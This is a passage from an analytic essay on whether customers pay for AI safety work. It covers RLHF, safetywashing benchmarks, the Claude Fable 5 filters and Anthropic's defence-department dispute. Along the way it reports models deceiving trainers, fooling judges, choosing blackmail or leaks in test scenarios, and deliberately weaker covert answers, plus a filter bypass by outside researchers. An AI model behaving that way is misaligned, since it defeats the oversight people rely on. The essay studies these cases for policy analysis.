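If the model becomes twice as dangerous to everyone, customers suffer $12 million of harm instead of $6 million. The company then has enough reason to pay for the $10 million measure, which also protects outsiders. This weakens the simplest version of the sceptics' case, which assumes that harm to customers stays fixed while harm to outsiders grows.

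Market demand for safety does not limit risk if the extra danger falls only on outsiders. One critic gave Garfinkel the example of American officials during the Cold War, who accepted a higher risk of accidents to keep nuclear-armed bombers in the air. One of the bombers crashed in Greenland in 1968, without causing a nuclear explosion. Denmark, which governed Greenland, had good reason to want safer arrangements but no power to impose them. Garfinkel accepts that such cases happen, but says they require a technology that is very useful and fairly safe for its owner, very dangerous for others, and slow to become safer. Nuclear weapons meet these conditions unusually well, and he finds it much harder to see how accidents with more ordinary AI products could threaten humanity's survival.

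Garfinkel's argument is also about accidents. He worries more about technologies that harm outsiders while working as intended, because their users have no reason to want them fixed. Grok, for example, gave users the pictures of undressed women they asked for. Similarly, a model that is better at cyberattacks is more attractive to an attacker, however dangerous it becomes for everyone else. Garfinkel therefore largely agrees with sceptics about the cases that trouble them most.

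### Benefits that also spill over

Stout argues that the capabilities that make AI dangerous also provide the best tools for defence. A bank that fears AI-assisted hackers can buy AI systems that detect them. The market for protection can therefore reduce a harm that the market for AI models does not address, and Stout worries that heavy oversight would slow the spread of these tools. The argument works well for cyberattacks on organisations that can afford security, but poorly for a woman whose photograph a stranger has altered, since she could have bought little to prevent it. Defence against an engineered epidemic is partly a public good, because early warning of an outbreak protects people who paid nothing for it.

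AI also helps people who are not its customers, and a company that ignores harm to outsiders will usually ignore benefits to them too. Suppose the $10 million measure delays a medical model, and patients who never deal with the developer lose $35 million in benefits as a result. The measure's full cost is then $45 million, more than the $40 million of harm it prevents. The company was right to refuse it, even though it didn't consider those patients. Anyone who says that markets provide too little safety should count such delays. They are a serious drawback of some kinds of safety work, but matter much less for a filter that stops a chatbot from making fake nude images of strangers.

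### A catastrophe that kills the developers too

The most interesting objection is that the largest harms wouldn't fall only on outsiders. If a powerful AI system killed everyone, its developers and their customers would die too, so a rational company ought to be terrified of that outcome. Askell and colleagues partly agree. They write that a company won't treat a widespread disaster as an externality if it also harms the company or its customers, but that the company may still give it too little weight.

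Developers' fear for their own lives is a real reason to invest in safety, but it covers a tiny part of what is at stake. Suppose everyone would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed, which implies that they value their lives at $10 million each. A developer with 10,000 employees would then have reason to spend $10 million on its staff's behalf to remove that risk, while a country of 300 million people would have reason to spend $300 billion.

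Customer demand doesn't make up for this shortfall in safety, even though customers would also die in a global catastrophe. A customer who refuses to buy from a reckless AI company is no safer from the catastrophe, because other people will keep buying, whereas someone who refuses to board a dangerous plane avoids the risk of a crash on it. Similarly, a developer has less reason to stop work if it expects a rival to continue.

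The economist Charles Jones has studied how much society should spend to reduce AI's existential risks, meaning the chance that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. As Leigh reports in the Australian Treasury lecture, Jones's main estimate is more than 8% of a country's annual income, even if people care only about themselves and not about future generations. This supports the objection that selfish people have ample reason to prevent extinction. But they have to pay for prevention collectively, and no developer can charge them for it.

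Another version of the objection is that developers press ahead because they believe their systems are safe, and would stop if they fully understood the danger. Their beliefs could be sincere and still be a poor guide to the risk. If ten companies estimate the danger of a project and only the most optimistic one goes ahead, its estimate is probably too low. Making that company pay for the harm it might cause would change little, because it doesn't expect to cause any. It would first need better evidence of the danger, and that evidence is itself a public good.

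## The case that customers pay for some safety work and not the rest

A view between Belfield's and the sceptics' is that customers pay for safety work that prevents failures they would notice and suffer from, but little else. They have little reason to pay for protecting strangers, such as the women in Grok's pictures, or for fixing faults they can't detect, such as ChatGPT Health's bad advice about asthma. The rest gets done only if a law requires it, a charity or government funds it, or people at the company believe they should do it.

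The division looks roughly like this:

| Safety work | Who notices a failure | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing hallucination | Users who check the answer, and businesses whose customers complain | Customers, for the errors they can catch |
| Reducing toxic output | Users, and anyone who sees a screenshot | Customers, especially businesses that fear embarrassment |
| Preventing data leaks | The business that owns the data, perhaps months later | Business customers |
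| Filters against misuse | Victims and investigators, but not the user, who got what he wanted | Developers, from conscience or fear of the law |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Possibly nobody, until someone uses the capability | Governments, charities and developers that volunteer |
| Research on hidden misaligned aims | Possibly nobody, because a model with such aims may behave well when watched | Charities, governments, worried developers and perhaps some businesses |

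Companies do some of this work voluntarily. Anthropic lists testing by British and American government institutes and by the non-profit METR among its voluntary commitments, along with research on future risks such as AI systems that do AI research. But it also warns business customers, in an information sheet, that a model that conceals its intentions could withhold critical information or mislead the people operating it. A bank that hands work to an AI agent has good reason to worry about that. However, it would struggle to tell whether Anthropic's research had solved the problem, so it might end up paying for a reputation for doing the research.

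### Looking safe and being safe

Akash, a reader who replied to both Belfield and Aschenbrenner in 2023, expects developers to spend heavily on avoiding another Bing. But he worries that commerce rewards systems that appear to do what users want, even though they may not really do it or may stop as they become more powerful. RLHF can remove visible misbehaviour, but he doubts that it will work on a very capable model that deceives its trainers. He would therefore tell companies that they have to solve some safety problems to sell a product, and that the others need more attention because the market isn't paying for them. He prefers this to telling them that they have to solve alignment to win the race. A company that solved only the problems that affect sales could fool itself into thinking its systems were safe.

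*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes how researchers tried to train a robot to grasp objects. The robot learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping and fooled the people judging it. A customer who sees only a chatbot's answers is in much the same position as those judges.

Another reader replied that the outside pressure Aschenbrenner expects could include tests that are harder to fool than customers are. That is a fair answer to Akash if somebody develops such tests in time.

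The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argues more broadly that the need to sell products distorts the research itself. It says alignment work often becomes "product development in disguise", and compares RLHF to a focus group. On this view, companies have learned to make a chatbot that sounds good, which is easier than making one that is good. For instance, ChatGPT avoids racial slurs, but when the author asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe an Asian student whose name began with M, both invented a shy, diligent girl called Mei.

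The example shows that polite output can coexist with a stereotype, but not that commercial alignment research is useless against larger dangers. The author accepts that OpenAI and Anthropic might do both jobs. A method can also start as safety research and become a product later, as RLHF did.

### How RLHF became a product

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and later led its language-model team, defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He had thought since 2015 that training on human ratings was the simplest plausible way to align AI. He also expected simple versions of this training to have problems, because people can't always judge the consequences of an action and a model might behave well until it could do great damage.

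Most researchers Christiano spoke to weren't interested in the deeper problems with training on human judgments, because they thought the judgments were too expensive for the method to be practical. He wanted to show that it could work, so that people would start fixing those problems. His colleague Geoffrey Irving's team completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. A follow-up made the method good enough for production, and some of the team began putting it into OpenAI's products.

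Critics say RLHF made AI more profitable and so hastened more dangerous systems. Christiano replies that RLHF mattered little to profits at the time, that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that someone else would have developed RLHF anyway. He guesses that his RLHF and language-model work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days. One critic answers that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT did as much for AI capabilities as a $10 billion investment. Christiano attributes ChatGPT's success mainly to its conversational form, its ease of use and the public's surprise at how good language models had become.

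Both accounts are a problem for Belfield's argument. If Christiano is right, safety training contributed less to ChatGPT's popularity than Belfield supposes. The critic considers RLHF enormously valuable, but says Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, was the only other capabilities-focused company to have set up a similar system before ChatGPT. So customers may pay a lot for a safety technique that already exists without giving anyone much reason to invent it.

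RLHF also helps people who never buy a chatbot. Guest and colleagues describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained only to be as helpful as possible. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leading AI researchers and named them. OpenAI did another round of RLHF to make the model less harmful before releasing it. Few businesses would want to offer the earlier version to their customers, and the change presumably benefited the researchers too.

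Some people call safety work that costs a company money an *alignment tax* and safety work that also increases its profits an *alignment windfall*. Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant, thinks it has found a windfall. It splits a research task into small steps that people can check, instead of relying on one large model to get everything right. Its users' reputations depend on the results, so they have reason to pay for this. AI that people can check step by step should also be easier to supervise when the stakes are higher.

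Christiano has a harder time answering the charge that RLHF covers up problems. He replies that researchers can still train models without it, and that companies would otherwise hide the same faults with other quick fixes. RLHF also gives researchers realistic examples to study of models misleading their overseers. These points address the worry that RLHF hides problems from researchers better than the worry that it hides them from the public, who see only the finished product. Guest and colleagues suggest that Microsoft could have used RLHF to make Bing's chatbot less blatantly misaligned, and that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't. The chatbot's outbursts alerted people to the problem without doing much harm.

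Christiano doesn't count every improvement in RLHF as progress on alignment. He wants more work on questions whose answers people can't easily judge, and on cases where a model has information that it doesn't give its users. Customers would have trouble noticing either kind of failure.

### When alignment work backfires

Guest and colleagues wrote their paper for governments, foundations and others who might fund alignment research in the public interest. They point out that AI companies already have strong reasons to make their systems more useful, so a charity that pays for work with the same effect may only save a company the expense. Companies are more likely to neglect large-scale risks, partly because of competition and externalities, and partly because usefulness is easier to measure. Users soon report whether a model has become more helpful, but nobody can easily observe that a rare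 disaster has become less likely.

Guest and colleagues therefore advise these funders to favour work that reduces large-scale risk a lot relative to how much it increases usefulness. Their examples include making models less likely to deceive people and building misaligned models in the laboratory to study how they behave. They also warn that supporting alignment could increase danger in four ways.

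Alignment work may speed up AI capabilities more than it improves safeguards. A better-behaved model brings in more money to train the next one, and researchers may describe ordinary capability work as alignment to get a grant. Alignment work may also create a false sense of security if a technique works on current models but fails on more powerful ones. It can also help a "bad principal", meaning a malicious person or organisation that the system obeys. For example, a dictatorship would benefit from a surveillance system that did exactly what the dictatorship intended.

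The remaining problem, which they call the dangerous valley, bears most directly on commercial incentives. In an invented example, releasing a model would earn its developer $100 million and bring society $200 million in total benefits, but might cause a disaster costing the developer $1 billion and society $20 billion. The developer gains from a release if the chance of disaster is below 10%, but society gains only if it is below 1%. If the chance is 20%, the developer does not release the model. If safety work cuts the chance to 5%, the developer releases it, and society faces an expected loss of $1 billion in return for $200 million in benefits.

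Customers could fund just enough safety work to make a release profitable for the developer but too risky for everyone else. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing, which would let a regulator block such a release. They still expect alignment work to do far more good than harm if funders take precautions.

### Safety scores that follow capability

If customers pay for capability, they may also pay for whatever kinds of safety come with it. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how closely safety and capability are linked. They collected the results of 26 language models, trained for conversation or to follow instructions, on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar abilities. They then gave each model a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the main pattern of variation in a set of data. This score accounted for about 71% of the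 variation in the models' results.

They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means that the more capable model is always the safer one, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means that the more capable model is always less safe. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.40 as low. Some of their results were:

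| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgments | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
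| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety tests rose closely with capability. A company could improve its scores on these tests by training a larger model and then advertise the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*. They criticise Google DeepMind for using part of a bias test called BBQ as a safety measure. The test's creators had included that part as ordinary question answering, for comparison, and scores on it had a 0.77 correlation with capability.

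The results fit the idea that customers pay for some kinds of safety and not others, but they don't prove it. Accuracy and helpful answers sell, and they improve with capability. Knowledge useful for weapons also increases with capability, and its victims would mostly be people other than the customers. But that correlation is almost guaranteed, because the test measures what a model knows, not whether its safeguards would stop it from sharing the information. Sycophancy is a more interesting exception, since it can harm customers and may still appeal to them, as later experiments on users' choices show. A safety problem can be important even if scores on it correlate highly with capability, but Ren and colleagues think such a problem will probably shrink as models improve, so safety researchers may do more good elsewhere.

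Newer work suggests that capability is an unreliable guide to safety. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied models released in 2024 and 2025. Scores on two tests of academic knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with success at retail customer-service tasks, which a business would pay for. The scores had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and almost no correlation with resisting jailbreaks. When Wang and colleagues added more models, the correlation for blackmail and leaks weakened to −0.16 and the one for jailbreaks rose to 0.34, so neither is dependable.

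Among models with similar knowledge scores, safety also varied by developer. In the fictional scenarios, Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. Wang and colleagues tested only a few models from each company and don't claim to have found the cause, but developers' choices could explain much of the difference. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, supports this. It reports that training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability much more than greater capability alone would predict.

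A business can't easily use such tests to find the safer supplier. Wang and colleagues found that three safety tests ranked the same 18 models differently. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B had the best score for not completing harmful tasks, but the test counts a failed attempt as safe. On another test, which asks models to judge records of agents' behaviour, the same model recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of 21 models on that test's headline score. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reports that developers still present results from standard tests as signs of safety progress.

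### The filters on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5. It was the same model as Mythos 5, which the company offered only to selected organisations, but with extra filters. When a filter flagged a request about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead and the user got a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It had deliberately made the filters broad enough to catch many harmless requests, and at launch they blocked nearly all questions about biology.

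The safeguards made the product less useful to paying customers in order to protect other people. A cancer researcher lost the help of Anthropic's best public model, mainly to protect people who might otherwise have died in an engineered epidemic. The work was also expensive. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams.

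The filters also made money, because they let Anthropic sell the model sooner. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. The filters therefore made commercial sense once Anthropic had ruled out releasing Fable 5 without them. A company that cared only about profit, and expected no trouble from courts or governments, might not have ruled that out. Another filter, against using Claude's answers to train competing models, also protected Anthropic's business.

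Three days after the launch, the United States imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, having learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's cybersecurity filter. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It argued that weaker models could find the same software flaws, but still trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, after more than two weeks without it, but the more restrictive version raised more false alarms in ordinary coding.

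Customers did succeed in changing some safeguards. Anthropic originally programmed Fable 5 to give deliberately weaker answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers were furious, and Dean Ball wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Anthropic apologised the day after launch and said it would make the restriction visible, but it did not remove the restriction. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* still lists some AI-development tasks among the requests that a weaker model may answer.

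Something similar happened with monitoring. Anthropic required businesses to let it keep their Fable 5 requests and answers for 30 days to look for misuse. Microsoft reportedly limited its employees' use of the model while lawyers reviewed the rule, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026). In September Anthropic introduced a system that lets businesses keep the records themselves while its software checks them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says that more than 100 customers helped design it, though these were large buyers that chose to take part. The Stack notes that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

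These customers objected to secrecy and to another company holding their data, and they got changes on both without ending the safeguards. Many probably put up with Fable 5's restrictions because the model was so good at everything else, so their continued use doesn't mean they wanted to pay for protecting strangers. They do pay for some of that protection, though. Anthropic charges for certain requests that its biology filter blocks before the model has answered, because free refusals would make it cheaper for attackers to probe the filter.

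Customers' complaints can also lead to better safety work. In August Anthropic retrained the biology filter to better distinguish harmless questions from dangerous ones, which reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results now usually get through, while virology and drug design are still restricted. A more precise filter is better for customers and cheaper for the company to keep. But people complain when a filter blocks a harmless question, not when it lets their dangerous one through, so Anthropic would learn very little from customers alone about where its filters are too weak.

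## What business customers require of AI suppliers

Businesses that deploy AI have good reason to care what it tells their customers, because courts can make them pay for its mistakes. But they may choose the model that does the job best at an acceptable price and deal with its faults in other ways.

### Answering for a chatbot

Jake Moffatt won his case against Air Canada even though its chatbot had linked to the correct policy on bereavement fares. Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had in effect suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.

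Damages of C$650.88 would be minor for an airline, but a chatbot can repeat a mistake. A hypothetical airline whose chatbot holds five million conversations a year and makes a false promise like this in one of every 10,000 would owe about C$325,000 a year if all 500 customers claimed. It should be willing to pay roughly C$160,000 a year more for a model that made half as many false promises, and somewhat more to avoid the complaints and bad publicity.

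The ruling also left deployers a cheaper option, which is to limit their liability by contract. Air Canada argued that its tariff, the contract under which it carries passengers, protected it from the claim, but it never produced the relevant pages, so Rivers rejected the defence for lack of proof. A better-prepared company might succeed with this defence. Its customers would then bear some of the loss, and it would have less reason to pay for a more accurate chatbot.

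Later failures cost deployers money without any court ruling. In April 2025, an automated support agent at Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, told a user that each subscription covered only one device. No such policy existed, and before the company apologised, some users said they were cancelling. That October, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government. Its staff had used an OpenAI model to help prepare the report, which cited nonexistent academic papers and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

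Deloitte kept using AI, and by December, according to Kahn, it had adopted Anthropic's Claude throughout the company and was helping to sell it to clients. A firm in Deloitte's position can look for a model that invents fewer references, but it can also tell its staff to check every reference, which protects it whichever model it buys.

### What businesses complain about

Failures of this kind seem to be common. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people in 105 countries in mid-2025, and 51% of those whose organisations used AI reported at least one bad consequence. Nearly a third of respondents reported one caused by inaccuracy. These figures don't separate minor mishaps from expensive ones or show whether anyone changed supplier as a result.

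Many companies are also disappointed with what they get for their money. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a survey by Bain, another consulting firm, in which 40% of nearly 1,000 companies reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were starting to realize how much they spent on Claude. OpenAI's Sam Altman called corporate worry about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far." McKinsey and Bain sell advice on using AI, so they have an interest in finding problems that advice might solve.

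A business worried about cost might buy a cheaper model and accept more errors. Or it might conclude that errors are why its savings are so small, because employees who have to check every answer save little time. In that case, it would pay more for reliability to get its money's worth.

### Protection for the buyer and for everyone else

Kahn writes that many business customers think Claude is harder than other models to push into revealing company secrets, producing hate speech or explaining how to make a biological weapon. A leak of secrets harms the customer directly. Hate speech from a company's chatbot insults whoever reads it and also hurts the company, whose name is on the product. The victims of a biological weapon would mostly be strangers to the customer.

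Salespeople have little reason to separate safety from reliability. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work. The questions she mentions are whether the model rarely hallucinates, follows instructions reliably and does what the customer asked. These qualities affect safety, since a false answer can do damage, but a buyer would ask similar questions about any software. A model could meet all three requirements and still help a fraudster who gave it clear instructions.

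Protecting the buyer can conflict with protecting everyone else. Anthropic's rule on keeping businesses' Claude Fable 5 requests to look for misuse was meant to protect third parties, but it made the product less attractive to the businesses paying for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists the rule among the likely reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026, along with a stronger rival model from OpenAI and customers' dislike of several recent versions of Claude. He doesn't estimate how much business Anthropic lost because of the rule.

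Contracts show a similar division. In late 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic offered business customers *indemnities* against copyright claims. Subject to conditions, the developer would defend a customer sued over the model's output and pay the damages. Authors and artists are not parties to the sale, but they can sue the customer, so the customer wants protection and the developer has a reason to avoid copying. The women whose photographs Grok altered had no comparable claim against a business that used Musk's models to summarise its email, so that business had no need to ask for an indemnity against them.

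Purchasing departments also use standards to judge what they can't test themselves. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including how it assesses risks. An auditor who certifies a developer under the standard checks the company's procedures. Certification helps buyers rule out careless suppliers, but a hospital can't use it to compare how often different models give dangerous advice.

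In regulated industries, buyers may screen AI suppliers before they compare products. The investment site inter.capital says that financial, legal, defence and healthcare customers check suppliers' governance and whether a model's decisions can be explained, and it credits Anthropic's published safety research with making Claude their default choice. The site cites no purchasing records, and it writes for potential investors. By contrast, Dubach (2026) says in *Two Anthropics* that competitive trials decided contracts with companies such as Pfizer and United Airlines. The insurer AIG, another customer, reported during an 18-month pilot that it could do its underwriting work eight to ten times as fast.

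Both could be right if a buyer first rejects suppliers that fail a minimum safety standard and then picks the best performer among the rest. A supplier would then need safety work to be considered, but performance would decide the sale, so a developer would have good reason to meet the standard and much less reason to exceed it.

### Why businesses buy Claude

Anthropic is the main example given for the claim that safety sells to businesses, and its sales are impressive. Mowshowitz gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. PitchBook (2026), a company that sells data to investors, estimated in June that businesses supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that more than 1,000 of them were spending over $1 million a year. It also estimated, conservatively, that for every $100 Anthropic's customers had spent a year earlier, the same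 group was now spending $140, even after counting those who had left.

Market share is harder to establish. Menlo Ventures released survey data in 2025 that gave Anthropic about a third of the business market, OpenAI 25% and Google about 20%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputed the figures, pointing out that it had more than a million business customers to Anthropic's 300,000. But Kahn also found that, in figures the two companies had given their own investors, Anthropic was slightly ahead in revenue from selling API access to its models, with $3.1 billion to OpenAI's $2.9 billion.

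The best evidence that safety contributed comes from Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships. Nick Johnston, who leads its technology partnerships, told Kahn that Salesforce's customers, especially those in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. Kahn adds that independent safety tests support their view. These customers had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, and they went to the trouble of asking Salesforce to change its arrangements. But they wanted security, which mostly protects the customer.

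Most of the other buyers in Kahn's article had different reasons:

| Customer | Use of Claude | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | AI features for its own customers | Customers in finance and health care thought it more secure |
| Figma | A tool that builds working prototypes from typed instructions | Its code was "consistently impressive" |
| IBM | Updating old business software | It worked well with older programming languages such as COBOL |
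| Microsoft | Office software | It was better at spreadsheets and presentations |
| Novo Nordisk | Reports on clinical trials | Compiling a report took minutes instead of 12 to 15 weeks |

A journalist chose these five customers, so they are not a random sample. Some may also have rejected unsafe suppliers before making the comparisons they described. Even so, Figma's choice is informative because the company kept using OpenAI's and Google's models for other features. If it had switched to Claude mainly because Anthropic was a more responsible company, it would have had reason to switch everywhere. Similarly, Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and relied on OpenAI's models for its office assistant, but it used Claude where Claude did better work.

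The survey figures also suggest that coding explains much of Anthropic's lead. According to inter.capital, Claude has between 42% and 54% of business coding work, and OpenAI has roughly 21%. Inter.capital calls the survey data independent, but the figures closely match ones that Menlo published in 2025. Claude's share is at least twice OpenAI's in coding, but only about a third larger in the market as a whole. If we assume that coding makes up a third of the market and that Claude has 42% of it, Claude's share of everything else would be only a percentage point or two above OpenAI's. A general preference for safer suppliers should produce a clearer lead in other work too, particularly in public-facing chatbots.

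Anthropic also had help from Amazon, which had committed $8 billion to the company and built Claude into its cloud service. Existing Amazon customers could use the model with data they already stored there, and a business might choose Claude for that convenience alone. Kahn found that most businesses would pay extra for even a slight advantage in accuracy on important tasks, but he thought this could change as competing models became more alike. Rob Thomas, IBM's chief commercial officer, told him that a coding tool built only on Claude would probably have been too expensive.

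Defenders of the safety explanation can reply that safety research produced some of this quality. Training a model to follow instructions is part of aligning it and also improves the code it writes, so Anthropic's researchers may have helped win customers who never thought about safety.

Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, thinks that public warnings about catastrophic risk helped Anthropic with business buyers, who took them as a sign of diligence. She suspects that these buyers would have trusted the company anyway. She points out that airlines learned to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising because it made passengers think of crashes. Passengers still care about safety even when airlines don't advertise it. Business customers may likewise care about safety but say little about it when they explain a purchase,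 because they assume that every serious supplier provides it.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market flotation on 26 October 2026. American law lets investors sue over serious misstatements in a prospectus, so Anthropic's statements there deserve more weight than a salesperson's remark. But companies write the risk section partly to protect themselves from those lawsuits, so they list almost anything that could go wrong, without balancing each danger against the business it might bring in.

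Anthropic's prospectus lists several ways its commitments could lose it business. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning that the company's dispute with the US defence department could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule. Customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy or demand extra protection in their contracts. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a broader warning that the company's position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) described a similar warning about lost revenue some weeks before the prospectus became public.

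Anthropic accepts that safety commitments can lose it customers, but mainly because of how the government might react, not because customers dislike the commitments themselves. A bank might be happy with Claude's limits and still hesitate to depend on a supplier that was in a dispute with the government.

Anthropic also warned investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. A customer's contract might promise full compensation for such an incident, but the customer could not rely on Anthropic or its insurers to pay it.

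Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company says little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus is supposed to focus on investors, so harm to outsiders belongs in it only if that harm could cost the company money. The filing therefore gives a rough idea of which harms Anthropic's lawyers expect to cost it money.

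Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic tried to sound like a normal company and played down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. If he is right, Anthropic presumably thought investors would dislike those costs. Yet it tells investors in its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that it is a public benefit corporation. Its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. Investors therefore can't assume that every safety commitment Anthropic keeps is good for sales.

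### A customer that wanted fewer limits

One customer, the defence department, objected to the commitments themselves. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year, $200 million contract to develop prototypes for national security. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for this kind of work but still prohibited the government from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

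Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives this sequence of events, drawn from a later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), ordered the department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the phrase. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. By then, Trump had said that he had told every federal agency to stop using them.

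Both prohibitions protected third parties, namely Americans whom the government might watch and people whom a weapon might select without human control. Neither made Claude more useful to the department, so the department had no commercial reason to pay for them, and it plainly regarded them as a defect. Such limits can also make a supplier seem unreliable to a buyer, because the supplier may refuse work that the buyer considers lawful and urgent.

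Anthropic sued, with mixed results. Dubach reports that in March federal judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (the First Amendment protects free speech). Nolan writes that the district court largely sided with Anthropic again in August. But on 25 September, in a case about a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's decision. The majority found "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude by the department or its contractors posed a national-security risk.

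Anthropic has asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, but the panel's decision stands for now. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argued on 20 November that the judges would probably agree, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The direct loss was small. Spread over two years, the contract was worth $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at roughly $14 billion a year in February. The indirect loss could be larger, because the ruling also covers defence contractors' use of Claude in the department's systems. A contractor might find it simpler to drop Claude altogether than to keep it out of only some of its work. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology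 trade association CCIA, argues that the decision widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

No such loss is visible in Anthropic's total sales. The news aggregator Particle News reports that annualised revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the beginning of June, while the dispute was at its height. Little of this growth can safely be attributed to the refusal, though some customers may have admired it. Demand for Claude was already growing about tenfold a year, and Anthropic was short of the computing power to meet it. The figures do show that a developer with a very attractive product can offend a large customer and still grow. A weaker company might have had to accept the department's terms.

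Dubach is more pessimistic and thinks safety is becoming a constraint on Anthropic rather than an advantage, because it slows some products, exposes the company to lawsuits and leaves it with "fewer customers it can serve". He expects the company to lose ground to competitors with fewer scruples. The dispute supports his point about customers, but he puts Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026 at roughly $10 billion, less than a quarter of the true figure. Even a real constraint can matter very little for several years while the market is growing this fast.

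The department is also an unusual customer because it wanted AI for surveillance and weapons and could label a supplier a security risk for refusing. An ordinary business that disliked one of Claude's limits could only complain or buy something else. Few businesses want to build autonomous weapons, so most would lose nothing from the prohibition on them and would have no reason to pay for it.

### Telling safety from quality

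Researchers could measure what businesses will pay for with an experiment in which purchasing managers choose repeatedly between two AI models. The descriptions would vary the price, how well each model does the buyer's tasks, how often it makes errors that harm the buyer, and how often it harms outsiders. From many such choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature contributes to a model's appeal:

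appeal = *a* × task performance + *b* × protection of the buyer + *c* × protection of outsiders − *d* × price

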